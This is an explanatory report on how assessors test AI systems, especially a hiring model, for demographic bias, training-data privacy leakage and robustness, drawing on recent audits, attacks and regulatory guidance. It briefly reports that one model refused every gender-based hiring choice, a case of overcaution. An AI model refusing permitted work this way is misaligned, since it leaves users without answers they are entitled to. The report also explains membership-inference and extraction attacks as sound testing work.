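Paired test cases reveal little about bias when the right decision is obvious. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 language models 15 pairs of emergency scenarios in two languages, varying the religious appearance, gender or race of the people involved. In six pairs, all describing violence in progress, the priority the models assigned hardly changed. All the measured bias came from the other nine, where the threat was less clear. An assessor of a hiring model should similarly include many borderline applicants.

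A model that chose at random would do well on paired prompts because it would favour neither group. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) criticises earlier studies for checking whether groups fare equally but not whether the model picks the better candidate. It proposes building pairs in which one candidate is better qualified by design, so that the same test can measure both.

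### AgentFairBench

Companies increasingly use language models to take actions, and a model that answers questions about groups fairly might still treat people unequally when it makes decisions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in hiring, lending and medical triage. It uses profiles with no demographic content and gives each one six names in turn, suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In hiring, the model has to score each candidate out of 100 and decide whether to advance them.

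The group tested each profile with up to five versions of the instructions. One asked for an immediate decision, and another added extra text to that request to check whether length alone made a difference. The other three asked the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information. The group collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

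Morla and colleagues first had to correct their own mistaken finding of substantial bias. For each profile, they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs on identical input. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, but noise accounted for almost all of this, because six random numbers spread wider on average than two. With normally distributed noise, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25. The gap should be compared with the spread of six scores that differ only by noise.

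| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, field and instructions | 34 |
| Spread between groups clearly wider than noise | 2, neither with a consistent order of groups |
| Statistically significant differences between groups | 4, all in hiring |
| Gap between highest and lowest group in those four | 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 |
| Impact ratio below 0.8 | 1 (0.77) |

The group tested for consistent differences by shuffling the six labels within each profile 10,000 times and checking how often chance produced gaps as large as the real ones. In all four significant cases, names suggesting White men scored lowest, the opposite of what most such studies set out to find. The impact ratio of 0.77 came from Claude Sonnet, which advanced 50% of profiles with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a difference of seven decisions out of 48 per group. Asking for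 more deliberation did not steadily increase the differences.

This is a careful study, but "agent" overstates what it tested, because every decision was a single response and no model used a tool or carried out a task in several steps. The study used 24 hiring profiles and 12 in each of the other fields, which is enough to detect large effects but likely to miss some moderate ones. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each for a better test. They also say that no one should cite a pass as clearance to deploy a system.

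### Whether benchmark scores predict unequal treatment

There is only weak evidence that a model with a good benchmark score will treat people fairly in use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short artificial tests of gender bias with three more realistic tasks, in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of users and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

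Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten large models. Eight tests detected bias. The other two, one of which was BBQ, detected almost none because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer. Agreement between the eight tests' rankings of the models was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), about what random rankings would produce. Adding six weaker models, to make real differences easier to find, did not make the rankings agree.

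Even the direction of bias depended on the format. When models had to choose between equally good candidates, they mostly favoured women, and in a similar test of social class they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote freely about people, they followed the usual stereotypes. The same model could therefore need opposite corrections in a screening tool and a story generator. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring choice between men and women. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals separately, since counting them as unbiased would give a model a better score for not answering.

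These findings have limits. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests themselves, with only 12 to 40 questions in each, and compared too few models to rule out weak agreement. They estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 38 questions in their hiring test and about 1,000 in another. The most useful evidence would come from comparing benchmark scores with decisions about real people, which neither study did.

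A model can also pass a test of its behaviour while still associating competence with particular groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and social class affected this representation even where the models' answers showed no difference between groups. Altering the representation changed the models' decisions in a hiring task. The association could therefore affect decisions, although the experiment does not show that it does so in ordinary use. Unusual instructions or applications might trigger the effect. This concern has empirical support from Karvonen and Marks, cited by Morla and colleagues, who found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

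A provider of a screening tool should test it on the task it will perform, with the instructions and kinds of documents it will receive. Public benchmarks are still useful for finding problems early, and a bad result on one deserves investigation.

### Small groups, combined groups and biased labels

In a group of ten applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. Test data that mirrors the population does not solve this problem, because a small minority makes up an equally small share of the sample. The assessor can include more people from small groups when measuring error rates, or combine several recruitment rounds.

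Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide a large difference. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the invented example also state their sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Group B | 64 of 200 (32%) | 112 of 200 (56%) | 176 of 400 (44%) |
| Both groups | 244 of 500 (48.8%) | 232 of 500 (46.4%) | 476 of 1,000 (47.6%) |

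The impact ratio is 0.88 by group and 0.95 by sex, both above 0.8. But men in group B are selected at only 0.53 times the rate of men in group A. Averaging over many groups can also hide bias in language model tests. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch test of bias against LGBTQ+ people, gave one model an overall score of 37 out of 100, which suggests little bias. The model's score for transgender people was 90, but low scores for other identities brought the average down.

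The hardest error to detect is past prejudice in the labels, the records of who was qualified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer judges reliability from references, but previous managers were quicker to call women unreliable than men for missing the same amount of work. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law.

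Suppose that in the invented example recruiters had wrongly recorded 40 qualified members of group B as unqualified, and that the model learned to repeat this error, selecting only eight of the 40. Group B would actually have 200 qualified applicants, or 50%, the same share as group A. The model would have selected 136 of them, or 68%, against 80% in group A. The test would still show 80% for both groups, because it relies on the recruiters' records. The gap in selection rates would be a sign of the problem, but a provider could dismiss it by citing group B's lower recorded qualification rate.

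An assessor can look for this by asking independent reviewers to reassess a sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing names or groups. Reviewers cannot correct for a real difference in qualifications that results from earlier injustice, such as worse schools. Hellman argues that an employer then has a moral reason not to carry the injustice forward, although other reasons may outweigh that one. A provider that reports only error rates takes the existing difference in qualifications as given, and should say so in its claim.

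## Testing privacy

Assessors need to review how an organisation handles personal data and, separately, test what the trained model reveals, because a provider can do well on one and fail the other. A hiring model can reveal whose job applications it was trained on even if the provider stored them securely and deleted them on time, and a provider whose model reveals nothing about anyone may still have left the applications on an open server.

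### What each kind of assessment misses

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, separated these two jobs in its opinion on AI models. It told authorities to review where training data came from, what personal data the developer filtered out, whether the training methods limit memorisation, and whether anyone had audited the code and documents. It covered attacks on the finished model under another heading.

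| Question about the invented hiring model | Can a data review answer it? | Can a model test answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful to train on old applications? | Yes | No |
| Does the provider keep applications too long? | Yes | No |
| Can staff open CVs they have no need to see? | Yes | No |
| Can an outsider tell whose applications trained the model? | No | Yes, for the attacks tried |
| Do the protections added in training work? | Only whether the provider planned them properly | In part |

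Good documentation can mislead a reviewer. It may show that the provider removed names and addresses before training, but colleagues would still recognise an applicant who moved from beekeeping to tax law, and the model may have memorised that applicant's CV. Tests are limited in a different way because, as the EDPB warned, success against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

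### Membership inference

Membership inference, or checking whether a given record was in the training data, is the most widely studied test of what a model reveals. It often works because models tend to be more confident and make smaller errors on records they were trained on.

To test the invented hiring model, the tester collects 1,000 applications that the provider used for training and 1,000 that it did not. The two sets must be alike in other ways, because if the second set came from a later year, the tester might only be detecting the year. The tester then submits every application to the model and records the model's confidence in the correct answer.

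High confidence on its own is weak evidence, since any decent model will be confident about an obviously strong applicant. Better attacks correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains for the purpose, some with the application in question and some without it. Suppose that models trained without one application give the correct answer an average probability of 60%, and models trained with it 95%. If the provider's model gives it 94%, the provider probably trained on that application. The best-known attack of this kind, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), turns the comparison into a score:

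Score = P(the model's result | the record was in training) ÷ P(the model's result | it was not)

LiRA estimates each probability by fitting a bell curve to the reference models' results. The tester flags every record whose score is above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records flagged.

Average accuracy is a poor summary of such a test. Two attacks on the invented model could each be right about 1,200 of the 2,000 applications, or 60%. The first flags 600 of the training records and 400 of the others, while the second flags 200 of the training records and none of the others. The first leaves plenty of doubt about everyone it flags, but the second exposes 200 people with near certainty. Those people often have unusual records, which a model is more likely to memorise than typical ones.

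Researchers therefore set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags very few of the records outside the training data, usually 1% or 0.1%, and report the TPR at that setting. The invented privacy claim uses 1% because the tester has only 1,000 outside records, and 0.1% of them would be a single record. The claim limits the TPR to 2%, but to prove this, a provider would need 12 or fewer flags among the 1,000 training records, as with the robustness claim.

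### Extraction of memorised text

Membership inference requires the tester to have the record already. Extraction attacks try to recover information the attacker lacks, so a successful one usually does more harm. They work because a model can learn individual training examples as well as general patterns. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers by the French data protection regulator, gives the example of a model that learns both what human faces have in common and the exact face of "individual no. 4589".

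A tester can give a language model the start of a training document and check whether the model continues it word for word. The tester can also mask the personal details in a document and check whether the model can fill them in. The report should give the number of attempts, since a phone number that appears once in 1,000 tries is harder to obtain than one that appears every time. It should also include results for ordinary questions, because users can come across personal data by accident.

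A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing, for example by working out a work email address from an employee's name and the company's usual format. Testers can allow for this by running the same prompts about people who were not in the training data and comparing the success rates. They should also switch off web search to test what the model itself has memorised, then switch it on again to test the product.

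### Testing a differential privacy claim

Developers can limit what a model reveals by adding random noise during training. Differential privacy states mathematically how strong that protection is. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's record, and M the training procedure. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair, taken in either order, and every set A of possible results:

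P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

At an epsilon of 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without that data. At an epsilon of 2, the limit is about 7.4 times. Delta is a small extra allowance, ideally close to zero.

This definition limits membership inference directly. Let A be all the results that would lead an attacker to say that the person was in the training data. If the person was in it, the chance of such a result is the attack's TPR. If not, it is the FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives:

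TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Rearranging the terms turns an attack into a test of a claimed epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, and delta is negligible. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 50, so epsilon is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the provider had claimed an epsilon of 2, the TPR could be at most 7.4 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, so the attack would appear to disprove the claim.

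A real audit must also allow for sampling error. With 1,000 records of each kind, those rates mean 50 correct flags and one false flag. On standard 95% intervals, the TPR could be as low as 3.7% and the FPR as high as 0.56%, so the audit would show only that epsilon is at least 1.9, which would not disprove the claim of 2. With 10,000 records of each kind and the same rates, the lower limit would be about 3.2, enough to disprove it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tiny number of false positives, so adding outside records helps most.

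*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit from Meta that does this conversion. It runs membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks on a company's own models. In one demonstration on small image classifiers, a membership inference attack gave a 95% interval for epsilon of −0.75 to 1.76. Epsilon cannot be negative, but the interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no leakage. PrivacyGuard's headline figure is the highest upper end of these intervals across all the thresholds tried. This is suitably cautious for a developer checking its own model, but an auditor trying to disprove a provider's claim needs the lower end.

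The usual intervals also assume that results for different records are independent, which is doubtful when the same model was trained on all the records. PrivacyGuard includes a separate method for that case.

### Bugs in privacy software

A proof that a method is differentially private does not guarantee that software implements it correctly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations.

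Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers. In the second run, it replaces the output of each noise-adding step with the output from the first run. Everything outside those steps should then be identical, so any difference means private data has leaked past the noise. The tool also measures how much the extra record changes the input to each noise-adding step, and compares this with the maximum change the programmer declared.

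In one of their examples, a program doubles a count before adding noise to it. An extra person changes the doubled count by two, but the programmer declared a maximum change of one. The program therefore adds half the noise it should, and the true epsilon is twice the claimed one.

The bugs in real libraries varied in seriousness. Synthcity, which generates synthetic data, added no noise in some circumstances. MOSTLY AI's software ran two steps that each used the full stated epsilon, but counted it only once. Opacus, a library for training neural networks, relied on the exact size of the dataset, which is meant to be secret under its privacy model. This matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

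The audit found no violations in several other libraries, including the tested parts of Google's and OpenDP's. Cebere and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove the code correct, because it covers only the datasets and code paths they tried. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there are probably more than the 13 violations they found. An assessor who receives a claimed epsilon should ask which library and version produced it, and whether anyone has tested that version.

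### How much the choice of attack matters

In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a range of attacks on the same image classifier. The last column of this table applies the formula for epsilon to some of their results, ignoring delta and sampling error.

| Attack | What it relies on | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Epsilon at least |
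|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | A separate threshold for each record | 80.5% | 0.24% | 0.9 |
| Merlin | How small changes to a record affect the model's error | 56.5% | 1.53% | 2.7 |
| LiRA | Reference models | 74.2% | 2.50% | 3.2 |
| Modified entropy | The model's confidence, with a threshold for each class | 82.0% | 8.92% | 4.5 |
| RMIA | Comparisons with many other records | 75.3% | 9.44% | 4.5 |

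The quantile attack had almost the best accuracy and the worst true positive rate. A provider that ran only this attack could report that its model leaked very little, even though RMIA identified about 40 times as many training records at the same false positive rate. A standard that required "membership inference at 0.1% false positives" without naming the attacks would allow that report.

The result of a privacy test also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Chen and colleagues compared an auditor, who knows which records were in the training data and can use them to tune the attack, with an outsider, who has to tune it on similar data. LiRA's accuracy was 74.15% for the auditor and 67.45% for the outsider, while the quantile attack scored the same for both. Testers should state which attacker they assumed, since the auditor's figure is closer to the worst case and the outsider's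 is closer to what a stranger could do.

Protection also affects some attacks more than others. When the group trained the model with added noise, LiRA's accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing, but the modified entropy attack still reached 70%. An auditor who used only LiRA would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the noise.

LiRA may deserve a better ranking than it gets here, because Chen and colleagues trained only five reference models where an attack needed them. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, who consider LiRA the strongest attack available, used 64 for image classifiers in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). They also cite evidence that on language models the attack was still improving at 256. The lesson is to run several attacks, report the highest result and disclose how much computing each attack used.

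### Whether membership inference is a real threat

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference attacks rarely endanger anyone's privacy. They reviewed 13 influential attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and checked whether each worked under realistic conditions.

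| Condition | How many met it |
|---|---|
| The model is at most 10 points more accurate on its training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| At least 95% of flagged records really were in the training data | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack does not have a high computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

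No attack met all four conditions. The third depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data to begin with. If that share is p, the share of flagged records that are correct is:

Precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Researchers normally test with equal numbers of training and outside records, so p is 50%. An attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% then has a precision of 98%. Jebreel and colleagues assume a p of 10%, which lowers precision to 85%. If only 1% of the candidates were in the training data, about two-thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms.

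They also argue that, paradoxically, an attacker can be certain of learning something sensitive about a person only if the training data covers the whole population, in which case everyone already knows the person is in it. They conclude that adding noise to defend against membership inference often reduces accuracy for little benefit. The loss of accuracy can also be greater for some groups than for others.

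Dodd and colleagues take the opposite view and treat membership inference as the standard measure of a model's privacy risk. They say it indicates practical risk and also sets a bound on other attacks, because anyone who can extract a record from a model can also tell that the record was in the training data. So a model that resists membership inference must also resist extraction. This holds only for the best possible membership inference attack, so the failure of a weaker one doesn't rule out extraction.

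Jebreel and colleagues make a good case that many published results come from unrealistic models. But this is mostly evidence that researchers have tested the wrong models, and weaker evidence that realistic ones are safe. Their demand for near certainty is also too strict, because revealing an 85% chance that someone attended an addiction clinic could seriously harm that person. They class any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, whatever the size of the models. Most attackers couldn't train dozens of copies of a large language model, but a small hiring model might take minutes to copy.

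The danger seems limited for the invented hiring model, because the attacker must already have a copy of the application and learns only that the provider trained on it. That could still matter to an applicant whose current employer has a copy of their CV and would be unhappy to learn that they had applied elsewhere. Membership inference is useful for measuring leakage, but the provider should also explain what membership would reveal and to whom.

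Dodd and colleagues estimate the risk with less computation. The developer compares the model's errors on its training data with those on held-back data, without training any reference models. For image classifiers, this predicted LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The estimate is accurate enough to show which of several models leaks badly, but too rough to check a limit of 2%.

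### What European regulators ask for

The AI Act's planned standards leave privacy mostly to data protection law, where the main question is whether a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it by reasonable means, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, a data protection authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

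The invented privacy claim would fail this test. Under its 2% limit, an attacker could identify 20 of the 1,000 people in the sample, about ten more than by chance. The provider could therefore meet the claim without having a good basis for calling the model anonymous.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft. Consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data about that person or infer something about the person from it. If any of these is possible, the organisation must analyse the data further. It can assess what each likely recipient could do or, more simply and cautiously, ignore differences between recipients.

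Inference is the main privacy concern for AI models. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft compares what someone could infer from a model trained with a person's data and from one trained without it. Differential privacy and membership inference use the same comparison, but the draft does not mention differential privacy. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how small epsilon must be.

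They mainly object that the draft calls for testing but does not explain how to tell a good test from a bad one. They want testers to validate their methods as laboratories do, on cases where the answer is known. For example, a tester could plant records in the training data and check how many the attack finds. Testers would then report the smallest leak the test can detect, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate leaks, and how uncertain the result is. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, one flag would be expected by chance among 1,000 training records. A few more would not stand out, so the test could miss a leak that affects several people.

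This sensible proposal would expose the provider that chose the quantile attack. It does not fully solve the problem of measuring the risk to each individual, though, because the legal test protects every person and an attack on a single record gives a very uncertain result. Brännvall and colleagues suggest reporting results for the most vulnerable records, which would at least prevent an average from hiding them.

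A provider that offers a model as a service can limit queries and change the service when someone invents a better attack, although it cannot take back answers already given. A provider that publishes the model's weights cannot withdraw them, so its privacy tests before release need a larger safety margin.

France's PANAME project is meant to produce a common software library for privacy tests, at least partly open-source, within 18 months. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) presented the project as a response to scattered research, experimental code that companies struggle to use, and the lack of a standard way to program the tests. PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation, leads development. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes knowledge of attacks, and the research project IPoP provides scientific leadership. The CNIL manages the work and supplies the legal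 framework.

In February 2026, the CNIL and its partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models, without pay. They asked on the application form whether applicants could supply reference models and, if not, what prevented them. Testing was due to start in April, possibly followed by a second round for the most active participants, with publication planned for the autumn. The CNIL warned that testing a model trained on personal data may itself count as processing personal data, so testers need a legal basis and must keep the results secure.

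## Testing robustness

Before starting a robustness test, a tester has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* calls these robustness "of what" and robustness "to what".

The performance measure to use in a robustness test depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children should block every harmful video, even if it also blocks some acceptable ones, and a shop may accept false alarms from software that catches most shoplifters. A test that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a rise in the more serious kind of error. The tester also needs a baseline for the system's performance under normal conditions and a limit on how far performance may fall below it.

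The changes that matter can differ even between similar systems. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, the researchers were concerned that someone might tamper with the images, so they ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the researchers trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, because it might have to work on a different population. Passing one test would not be evidence that a network could pass the other.

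The contrast partly reflects what the researchers chose to study. A kidney cancer network must also work on slides from other hospitals, so a careful assessor might run both kinds of test on it. The tuberculosis test changed the labels as well as the patients. The American labels covered features associated with the disease rather than confirmed cases, which could itself lower the score. Still, no single test would have served both studies, which is why *Lost in Vagueness* recommends standards for particular sectors as well as general ones.

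| Method | What it measures for the invented hiring model | Main cost | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy on reformatted CVs or another employer's applicants | Preparing realistic test data | Changes that nobody included |
| Worst-case search | Share of applicants judged correctly despite every change the search tries | Many queries for each CV | Harmful changes that the search missed |
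| Formal proof | Share of applicants for whom no allowed change can cause a wrong decision | Computing time, especially for large networks | Changes outside the stated range |
| Fault tests | Share of applications handled correctly when a component fails | A safe copy of the system and repeated runs | Other faults and combinations of faults |

### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

The usual test of this kind for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. It applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The tester runs the classifier on all 95 altered copies of the test set and compares its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. This takes fairly little computation, since the classifier processes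 each altered image only once. The report should include results for each kind of damage, because a classifier with a good average may do well on images with snow but fail on slightly blurred ones.

Other tests use data from a different source. ImageNet-R, for example, contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries and other artistic versions of objects in 200 ImageNet classes. These images have no unaltered originals, so testers compare results on them with results on ordinary photographs from the same classes. Some of the difference may arise because the artistic images are inherently harder to classify. An assessor who compares a hiring model's accuracy at two employers has the same problem if one employer's applicants are easier to judge.

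In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar images. Recent models learn from huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. The group therefore created six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models on them. The new test separated the models much more clearly than older tests did. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people who took it.

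The new test is harder partly by design, because the group adjusted the highest level of each distortion until either people or a typical model did no better than chance. Whether a model's familiarity with a distortion matters also depends on the provider's claim. Training on blurred photographs doesn't matter if the provider claims that the model can read blurred photographs, but it does if the provider cites the result as evidence that the model can handle changes nobody foresaw.

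### Reformatted CVs

In the invented example, the provider and the employer agree that converting CVs to another layout may lower overall accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. The hiring model makes the right decision on 800 of the 1,000 original CVs, or 80%, and on 740 of the reformatted ones, or 74%. The 6-point drop is within the tolerance, but it may differ between the two groups.

The same drop can involve very different numbers of applicants, as two possible versions of the result show.

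| | 60 decisions change | 260 decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions that become wrong | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions that become right | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy after reformatting | 74% | 74% |
| Largest plausible drop in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.6 points |

The last row allows for sampling error at the conventional 5% significance level. If the provider has to prove that the true drop is no more than 8 points, it succeeds when 60 decisions change and fails when 260 do. The tester should therefore report how many decisions changed in each direction, as well as the two accuracy figures. An employer that cares about consistency might want a separate limit on changed decisions, since in the second case 260 applicants would have received a different answer because of the layout.

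Experiments suggest that real models may be this unstable. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that had altered the candidate's qualifications. Small open-weight language models then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job.

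The best model, a version of Llama, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. But changing the presentation of both CVs in the same way altered the outcome of 29.6% of its comparisons, and 41.4% of those made by another model, Mistral. Not all of these changes were serious reversals, because some comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, and a tie that became a narrow lead counted as a change. However, real applicants use different layouts from one another, which could make the problem worse.

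A stable model can still perform poorly. A simple keyword-matching program changed its answer in only 4% of comparisons, partly because the rewritten CVs kept most of the keywords, but it ranked the stronger candidate higher in just 48.8% of pairs. Llama's result also depended on the set-up, falling from 78.1% to 62.2% when Chen and Xiao did not use the chat format designed for it.

### Worst-case search

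An earlier test of the invented hiring model put one misspelling in each job title, and 15 of the 1,000 decisions changed. A worst-case test asks whether *any* allowed misspelling would lead to a wrong decision. If f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and Δ the set of allowed changes, then for n inputs:

Accuracy under attack = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ with change δ) = yᵢ]

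The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "min" takes the worst result over all the allowed changes, including no change. An input therefore counts as correct only if the model is right every time. The result can be much lower than the accuracy for any single change. If the invented model scored 74% on each of two layouts, its worst-case accuracy over both could be from 48% to 74%, depending on how many applicants it misjudged on both.

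A 20-letter job title has 500 misspellings that replace one letter with another, so a tester could try them all. There are 118,750 that replace two letters. For images, the rule usually limits how much each colour value may change, for example by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which still leaves far too many combinations to try. Testers therefore use search methods that look for the most harmful change.

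A search can miss harmful changes that exist, so it may overstate a model's accuracy under attack but never understate it. Suppose a quick search of one-letter misspellings finds a harmful one for 100 of the 800 applicants whom the invented model judged correctly. The tester would report 70% accuracy under attack. If trying every one-letter misspelling would have found a harmful one for 150 of the 800, the true figure is 65%.

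*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of published ImageNet models under a single attack method run for 100 steps and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods. One model's accuracy was 48.4% under the single method and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another's was 46.0% and 43.1%, so the weaker test ranked the two models in the wrong order.

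Many published defences once looked more robust than they were for this reason. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than 10%. Common reasons for the inflated results were that the attack's search settings were badly chosen, or that the defence hid the signals the search follows without removing the underlying errors.

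Researchers now have better ways to check a search:

- *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats earlier advice to adapt the search to the defence, use several different methods and confirm that each has run long enough to stop improving.
- *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks methods by how close their results come to the best that any method has found. The best known result may still miss something.
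- *Auto-ART* (2026) limits changes in several ways, for example by the largest change to any one value or by the overall size of the change, because a model that withstands one kind may fail against another.

The main burden is computing. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a search needs dozens of forward and backward passes through the network for each image. Its researchers used a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computing, and their results were about 0.5% higher than the official ones. They disclosed this small error, but figures from two providers that shortened the test in different ways would not be comparable. If the unfinished European robustness standard requires a measure of accuracy under attack, it should specify the searches and their settings.

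The main public ranking, RobustBench, does this for image classifiers by running AutoAttack on every model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 models trained to resist attack in RobustBench's four rankings in July 2026, and the newest model was from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. An attacker could therefore make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right.

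Models that resist attack also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with conventionally trained networks of the same design and found average accuracy gaps of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the ranking. The best conventional CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%. A buyer who sees only the robust model's two scores can't make this comparison, so the provider should also report a conventional model's accuracy. None of these figures is evidence about a hiring model, because the benchmarks test tiny changes to the pixels of photographs.

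### Formal proof and statistical estimates

Verification software calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of a network could produce for any input within a stated range of changes. If the right answer still scores highest in the least favourable combination of these values, this proves that no change in that range can cause a wrong decision.

These ranges can be too wide. Suppose an input x can be anywhere from 1 to 2.5, one part of a network computes 2x, another copies x, and the network selects an applicant if the first value minus the second is above zero. Taken separately, 2x is at least 2 and x is at most 2.5, so the difference could seem to be as low as −0.5, and the software cannot yet rule out a rejection. If it splits the range at 1.75 and checks each half separately, the lowest possible differences are 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 and 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. Both are above zero, so the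 network selects the applicant for every allowed x. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification programs. A typical task specifies one network, one image, a limit on how much the image can change and a time limit. A set of tasks can take at most six hours in total, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. At that rate, checking all 1,000 applicants in the invented example could take 60 hours, and the results would apply only to those applicants.

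The software may run out of time before it determines whether a decision is safe. Suppose 700 applicants' decisions withstood the quick search for misspellings, and the software proves 600 of them safe but runs out of time on the other 100. The true accuracy under attack is then between 60% and 70%. Reporting both ends of the range is more informative than reporting either alone.

Verification programs can also be wrong. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. When programs disagree, a program that reports a failure must produce an input that demonstrates it. Rounding makes some cases hard to settle, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but a running network rounds its numbers. A decision very close to the threshold might therefore change on a different computer.

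Statistical methods are a less demanding alternative. If 1,000 randomly chosen changes leave a decision unaltered, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such changes would alter it. This is good evidence of robustness to accidents that resemble the random changes, but weak evidence of robustness to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker needs only one change that works.

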